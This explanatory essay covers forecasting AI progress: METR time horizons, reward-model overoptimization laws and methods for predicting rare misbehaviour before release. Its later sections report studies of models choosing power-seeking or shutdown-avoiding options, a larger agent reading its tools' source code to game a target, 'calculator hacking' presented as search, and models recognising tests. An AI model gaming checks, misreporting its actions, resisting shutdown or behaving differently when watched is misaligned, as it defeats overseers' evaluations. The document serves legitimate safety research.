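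These predictions show how much a forecaster can miss by following an older trend, but they did not come from Cotra's model, so they don't show which part of it failed. Todd was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted a rate halfway between the old and the new. He also thinks he underrated early gains on benchmarks, such as a rise from 2 to 4 percent, which he now counts as equal to a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

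Mathematics and programming are also the subjects where reinforcement learning helps most, so a scorecard consisting mainly of tests in these subjects would exaggerate how far forecasters underestimated AI in general. Forecasts of AI use at work were much closer. Most people expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7 percent.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent. However, the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected annualized revenue of $38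 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's at about $65 billion.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Cotra defined transformative AI by economic growth, but her formula has no term for the time companies need to reorganise their work around AI. Because of that delay, AI can solve famous mathematical problems years earlier than expected while the economy grows at close to its usual rate.

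## METR time horizons: forecasting from capability trends instead of compute

Cotra and Davidson forecast transformative AI from compute, so they had to guess how capable a model would be after a given amount of training. Forecasters can avoid that guess by measuring what AI systems already do and extending the trend over time. The evaluation group METR published the best-known forecast of this kind in March 2025. It tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long skilled people need to do the task.

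### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Software scores every attempt.

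To find out how long the tasks take, METR timed professionals with about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length. For 21 tasks METR had to rely on researchers' estimates. It then gave each AI model a set of tools, let it try every task about eight times, and fitted this curve to its successes and failures:

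chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The task's length is t, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 percent chance of success, so h is its 50 percent time horizon. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3, the best model in the paper, was 110 minutes.

Horizons at 80 percent reliability were four to six times shorter. If we assume a ratio of five for o3, β is 0.86 and the curve gives these chances:

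| Length of task for a person | o3's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 22% |
| 24 hours | 10% |

A company that wants to leave an AI agent unsupervised needs the reliability in the top row. Someone misusing a model might be satisfied with the bottom row if failed attempts matter little to them. But repeated attempts help less than you would expect from the curve, which averages over tasks of very different difficulty. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

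The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that AI has trouble with some spatial puzzles people solve quickly, but can quickly do other things that would take people extremely long. He still thinks the trend is clear enough to suggest that METR is measuring something real.

### How fast horizons are growing

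Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. From GPT-2 to o3, horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240. Horizons at 80 percent reliability doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days. METR also tested linear and faster-than-exponential growth, and both fitted worse.

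Extending the trend line put a one-month horizon, or 167 hours of work, at about mid-2029. METR chose that length partly because new employees often start to be useful after about a month. But o3 was well above the line, and progress since the start of 2024 looked faster. If that pace continued, a one-month horizon could come in 2027 or even late 2026. Only seven leading models had come out in that period, so METR had little confidence in the faster trend.

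The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, but the growth rate stays about the same. Even a tenfold error in every horizon would move the forecast by only 3.3 doublings, or less than two years at the original pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later reanalysis, supports this. When it allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

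The choice of tasks matters more. In January, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. The models had not changed, so these differences came mostly from the tasks. The figures predate a correction that METR made to its curve-fitting in March.

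### Models near the top of the suite

METR can measure a horizon well only if its suite contains many tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. Time Horizon 1.1 doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours, but only to 31, and METR had timed people on just five of those. These were soon too few to measure new models precisely. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, has a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 207 days, the ends of that interval are about two years of progress apart.

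In May METR warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, that values above 16 hours were unreliable. It could not easily solve the problem by timing people on longer tasks. Having three professionals each spend a month on one task would take about 500 hours, a fifth of all the human time recorded for the first paper, and some of them would probably fail.

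In November, METR introduced a new suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the suite are estimates. It also cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

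We can check the earlier trends against that result. The table starts with o3's time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 and projects it 17 months forward.

| Doubling time | Horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days (first paper, 2019 to 2025) | 10 hours |
| 109 days (original suite, since 2024) | 49 hours |
| 89 days (Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024) | 103 hours |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours |

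The comparison is rough because the task suites differ, but the long-run trend clearly underpredicted. The faster trend on the original suite came close, although METR had good reason to distrust it at the time. Even with the right method, forecasters had to choose which years to fit. Cotra faced the same choice in January 2026, when she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year.

### A trend without a cause

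Time horizons avoid several problems with forecasts based on compute. METR tests the finished model as an agent with tools, so the result reflects all of the developer's pretraining and post-training. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so it looks like a step backwards on a compute chart, but a time horizon measures how much work it can do. The tools also have some effect on the result. When METR ran the same tasks with different evaluation software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164.

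The trend's disadvantage is that its only input is the date. A developer cannot enter the size of a planned training run and get a horizon, so the trend can't replace effective compute in deciding when to test a model during training. It also can't predict a change in pace. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would imply very different ceilings. The same problem arises when fitting S-shaped curves to reinforcement learning runs that stop early.

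Kwa and colleagues thought that training models to act as agents and automating AI research would probably speed up the trend, and that limits on compute could slow it down. The size of that slowdown would depend on how closely time horizons are linked to compute. Whitfill and colleagues found that training compute and time horizons had historically both grown three- to fourfold a year. A causal link is plausible because developers need compute both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, though the correlation alone doesn't establish one.

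Suppose time horizons grow at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so that halving the growth rate of compute doubles their doubling time. The table starts with a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026.

| Doubling time | One month of work (167 hours) | One year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months, the recent pace | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| 6.8 months, the pace from 2019 to 2025 | November 2027 | November 2029 |
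| 13.6 months, half the 2019 to 2025 growth rate | January 2029 | January 2033 |

A compute slowdown would therefore matter much more for distant milestones than for near ones. The estimate is probably too pessimistic if better algorithms can make up for some of the missing compute, as Kwa and colleagues expected.

Progress since 2024 also doesn't fit a simple proportional rule, because horizons began to grow about tenfold a year without a matching speedup in compute spending. Reinforcement learning is a likely reason, since developers could at first scale it up cheaply. If so, growth should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, and some observers expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November does not yet show a slowdown.

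AI's contribution to research might be offsetting such a slowdown. Cotra points out that this contribution would have to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its former pace, because developers would use up the easy improvements sooner while the number of human researchers grew at about its old rate. If AI improves faster than this requires, progress could accelerate further, and Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. Forecasters cannot distinguish these possibilities by drawing a line through release dates. They would need to know how much compute and AI labour go into research, and companies publish little about either.

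### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a second measure of capability over time, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which works somewhat like an IQ score. Epoch uses many models' results on many benchmarks to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. This places models on a shared scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, and the scale remains usable when one benchmark becomes too easy.

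Progress on the index became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, about when time horizons also began growing faster. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled also relies on a version of the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an interval of 1.3 to 3 times for that speedup and describes the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Cotra describes it as the previous 12 months. Either way, the comparison begins after the first acceleration, so the new pace would be about four times that of 2023 if the two measurements are compatible.

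Neither scale has natural units, so equal steps on either one may not represent equal gains in ability. In the kind of model behind such an index, for example, two steps that are equal by the formula might raise the chance of passing a test from 50 to 73 percent and then from 73 to 88 percent.

Hours have a similar problem, although they look like a more natural unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

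This could explain part of the acceleration. On Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes in 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour in early 2025, so the leading models crossed most of the easy range between those releases. But growth stayed fast afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes about nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling every 3.7 months in the range where Fithian found that difficulty increases steadily.

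The two measures are also less independent than they seem. Both depend on tests whose answers software can check, and developers train models on that kind of problem. If reinforcement learning improves performance on these tests more than on other work, both measures will rise faster.

### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

*How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks in the original suite were in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models, and most of those involved cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning. A developer could buy or generate similar problems for training, and solving one or two more tasks would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The essay argues that companies focus on these skills for their own reasons, so the trend may not apply to other work. It does not accuse them of trying to improve their METR scores.

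METR looked for this problem in its first paper. It scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. In later work, METR found exponential trends in other fields too, though the time horizons differed greatly between fields. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. These results are good evidence that progress is not confined to one set of tasks, but even METR's messier tasks were scored automatically. When people judged the whole result instead, performance dropped substantially.

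METR's human times also come from people who are new to the task. On a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours, though an experienced employee might finish it in a few minutes.

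That difference matters for interpreting figures OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with horizons estimated from models' scores on Epoch's index. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the strongest models available in September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, while the internal figures were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

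If the companies measured tasks by how long their own experienced staff would need, that alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Some tasks may also be impossible as given. If 15 percent were, a model would have to complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. Naam's estimates are also not METR measurements, and 26.7 hours is above the range in which METR considered its task suite reliable. But these explanations would not easily account for a growing gap, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Anthropic has not released comparable data.

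In METR's randomised trials, AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models speed them up, but METR no longer trusts its method to measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they didn't want to do that work without AI. This probably makes the measured benefit too small. Others ran several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer showed how productive they were.

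The new suite also tests judgement directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results did not surprise the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay from the same month by Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

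The judgement tests are better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Two verbal ratings are not enough to tell whether that improvement is slower than a tenfold increase in time horizon. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters do not yet have a trend to extrapolate for the ability to choose a research direction, which matters a great deal to how far AI can automate its own development.

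## Scaling laws for safety problems themselves

Training compute and time horizons help forecasters predict what AI will be able to do, but not how well it will behave. Some researchers have fitted curves to safety problems directly. They measure how far a model goes wrong when training rewards the wrong thing, or how often it gives out dangerous instructions, and extrapolate the trend. These forecasts avoid the uncertain step of predicting capability from loss.

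### Reward-model overoptimization

In RLHF, developers usually train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the language model to get high scores from it. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, some training against it improves the answers, but too much produces answers that score well but that people like less. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

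In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the point at which optimizing a language model against a reward model stops improving its output. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

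They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both, they measured the distance d from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence between the new model and the original. The gold score R fitted these formulas:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d)

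The constant α represents the initial benefit of optimization, and β how strongly overoptimization counteracts it. Gao and colleagues published the fitted values only in charts, so take α = 1 and β = 0.2 as an illustration. The best-of-n score peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero:

d = α / 2β = 2.5, where R = 1.25

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 would lower the gold score to 1.16, although the proxy score would rise.

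β falls roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. If β fell to 0.15 in the example and α stayed the same, the peak would move to about 180,000 answers and a score of 1.67. In practice, α also changes with proxy size for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, α is nearly constant and the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 nearly doubles the distance at which a developer should stop, so even a small error in the fit could lead them to stop well before or after the peak.

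Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that it still held. The formula describes averages, and results for single questions are much less regular. When the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, "A sponge" got the highest proxy score among 10 answers. Among 100, the top answer by proxy score was about a tornado, which the gold model scored far lower than the sponge. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge.

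A developer training a real assistant sees the proxy score but has to pay people to measure the true score. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. They also warned that their laws might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the models they studied could not do.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They studied how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, for which the earlier work had found no clean law. The peak rose in line with the square root of ln M, which grows very slowly and is only 40 percent larger for 300,000 comparisons than for 600. In their theory, the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with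 the logarithm of M. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted the scores about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

Aouad and colleagues left tests with human preferences, and with actual training of the language model, to future work. The evidence for these laws therefore still comes mainly from experiments that use an AI model in place of human judgement.

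### Forecasts of rare behaviours

Developers may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to people who send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. Most of the group, which included Jared Kaplan, worked at Anthropic.

Their method relies on the fact that a prompt that got a safe answer once may get a harmful one on another try. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability p of a harmful answer and converted it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then took the ten highest scores and fitted a straight line:

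ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives the score to expect from the riskiest of n prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events, justifies this extrapolation.

In practice, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm of the riskiest prompt's chance of producing harmful output by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harmful instructions, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 32,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4.5, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor twice more gives an exponent of about −2.5 for 100,000 prompts, or a chance of 1 in 340.

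Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base models, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

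But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors are in forecasts of the tiny probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the group sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The typical error was only a factor of 1.5.

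The method also worked for misaligned actions. The group wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the bad choice the more likely one.

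All of these forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't, and people trying to misuse a model will try another approach when one fails. None of the experiments reached the billions of queries that popular models handle. A follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), forecast risk reliably on held-out queries, but the held-out set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes agents so that their worst failures are easier to forecast.

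### Whether misalignment grows with scale

The law for rare behaviours extrapolates from few prompts to many on an existing model, so a developer can't use it to predict how the next, larger model will behave. Researchers have also looked for trends across model sizes, but the results are much less regular.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave models each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

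error = bias² + variance

A model's errors have high bias if it always picks the same wrong option, and high variance if it picks different options each time. The group calls the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". This share should be low for a model pursuing the wrong goal and high for an accident-prone one.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or acted. The effect of size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed flat or rose, though the group calls this trend noisy. The clearest size trend came from a synthetic task, in which transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters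 imitated a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As those models grew, bias fell much faster than variance.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a bad goal, but their trends with model size are too irregular to extrapolate that far. A model can also become much safer while its incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, rises. If bias² fell from 0.30 to 0.06 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, incoherence would rise from 25 to 45 percent while total error fell by nearly three quarters. Most of the tasks they tested also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would come to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing, as in overoptimization.

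Other trends depend heavily on which models the researchers include. *Emergent misalignment* is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example to misbehave in unrelated situations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 13 models on insecure code and found that larger ones became more misaligned, with size explaining 45 percent of the variation. But models above 200 billion parameters drove the correlation. The smallest models barely changed, so anyone extrapolating from them would have forecast almost no problem.

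*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a steadier pattern in six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, that were trained repeatedly on their own outputs. Compliance with harmful requests fell in the smallest model, but the change in compliance rose steadily with model size, and the largest model's compliance increased the most. The result covers only one model family and one training method. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared a smaller and a larger model in each of two families, on tasks that put agents under pressure to meet a performance target. In one family, the larger model behaved worse because it read the source code of its tools and found ways to game the target. In the other family, the larger model was better at identifying the consequences of a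 shortcut and refused to take it.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, argues that such results conflict because researchers treat alignment as one property. Canale, an independent researcher, proposes a separate law for each problem:

B = aN^α

The effort B needed to reduce a safety problem to a fixed level can be modeled as B ∝ N^α, where N is the model's size. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. A preregistered reanalysis of text classifiers with 8 million to 2.6 billion parameters gave α = 0.60 for the compute needed to make them resist attacks, so a model ten times larger would need about four times as much compute.

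On Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, Canale found exponents of −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated preferences. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, the estimate was 0.89, too uncertain to rule out a value of 1 or more. The exponents for false answers and risky preferences rose towards 1 among the larger models. Canale proves that such a rise occurs whenever the total effort is a sum of several power laws, because the steepest one eventually dominates. Fits on small models therefore underestimate the effort that larger models require. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

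### Forecasts used before a release

There is little public evidence that a developer has used any of these laws to decide whether a model was safe to train or release. The closest published practice is at OpenAI, which forecasts misbehaviour without a scaling law. It takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer from each, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often the replacements are bad. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the results have helped "inform mitigations and deployment decisions", but does not describe a specific decision.

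OpenAI tested this method outside the laboratory by comparing its forecasts with what happened after release. The median error across several GPT-5 models was a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that they fixed their final forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation did no better than assuming that each frequency would stay the same as in GPT-5.2, but it did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose frequency changed by at least half.

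The forecast was least accurate for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so it misses the disasters that Jones and colleagues wanted to forecast. Williams and colleagues cite that forecasting work as one way they could extend their method to such cases.

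### Models that recognise tests

Forecasting from test results also means assuming that the model will behave the same way after release. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour, it labelled 99 to 100 percent of those from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the ten highest scores in Jones and colleagues' method will be too low, and so will the line extrapolated from them. Using more test prompts of the same kind would make the forecast more precise but would not correct this bias. Similarly, if larger models are better at spotting tests, misbehaviour could appear to decline with scale even though larger models behave no better in actual use.

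Researchers could try to correct for this if awareness of being tested followed its own scaling law. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claimed that it does, based on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but left out the Qwen family because its results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen 2.5 and found no simple power law. It measured how well a classifier could tell tests from ordinary use by reading a model's internal activity, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Qwen 2.5, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.79 between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, then fell to 0.69 at 7 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion.

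OpenAI's replayed conversations avoid much of this problem for everyday misbehaviour. But past conversations rarely give a model an opportunity to cause serious harm, so a developer who wants to know what the model would do with one has to invent a situation that the model may recognise as a test.
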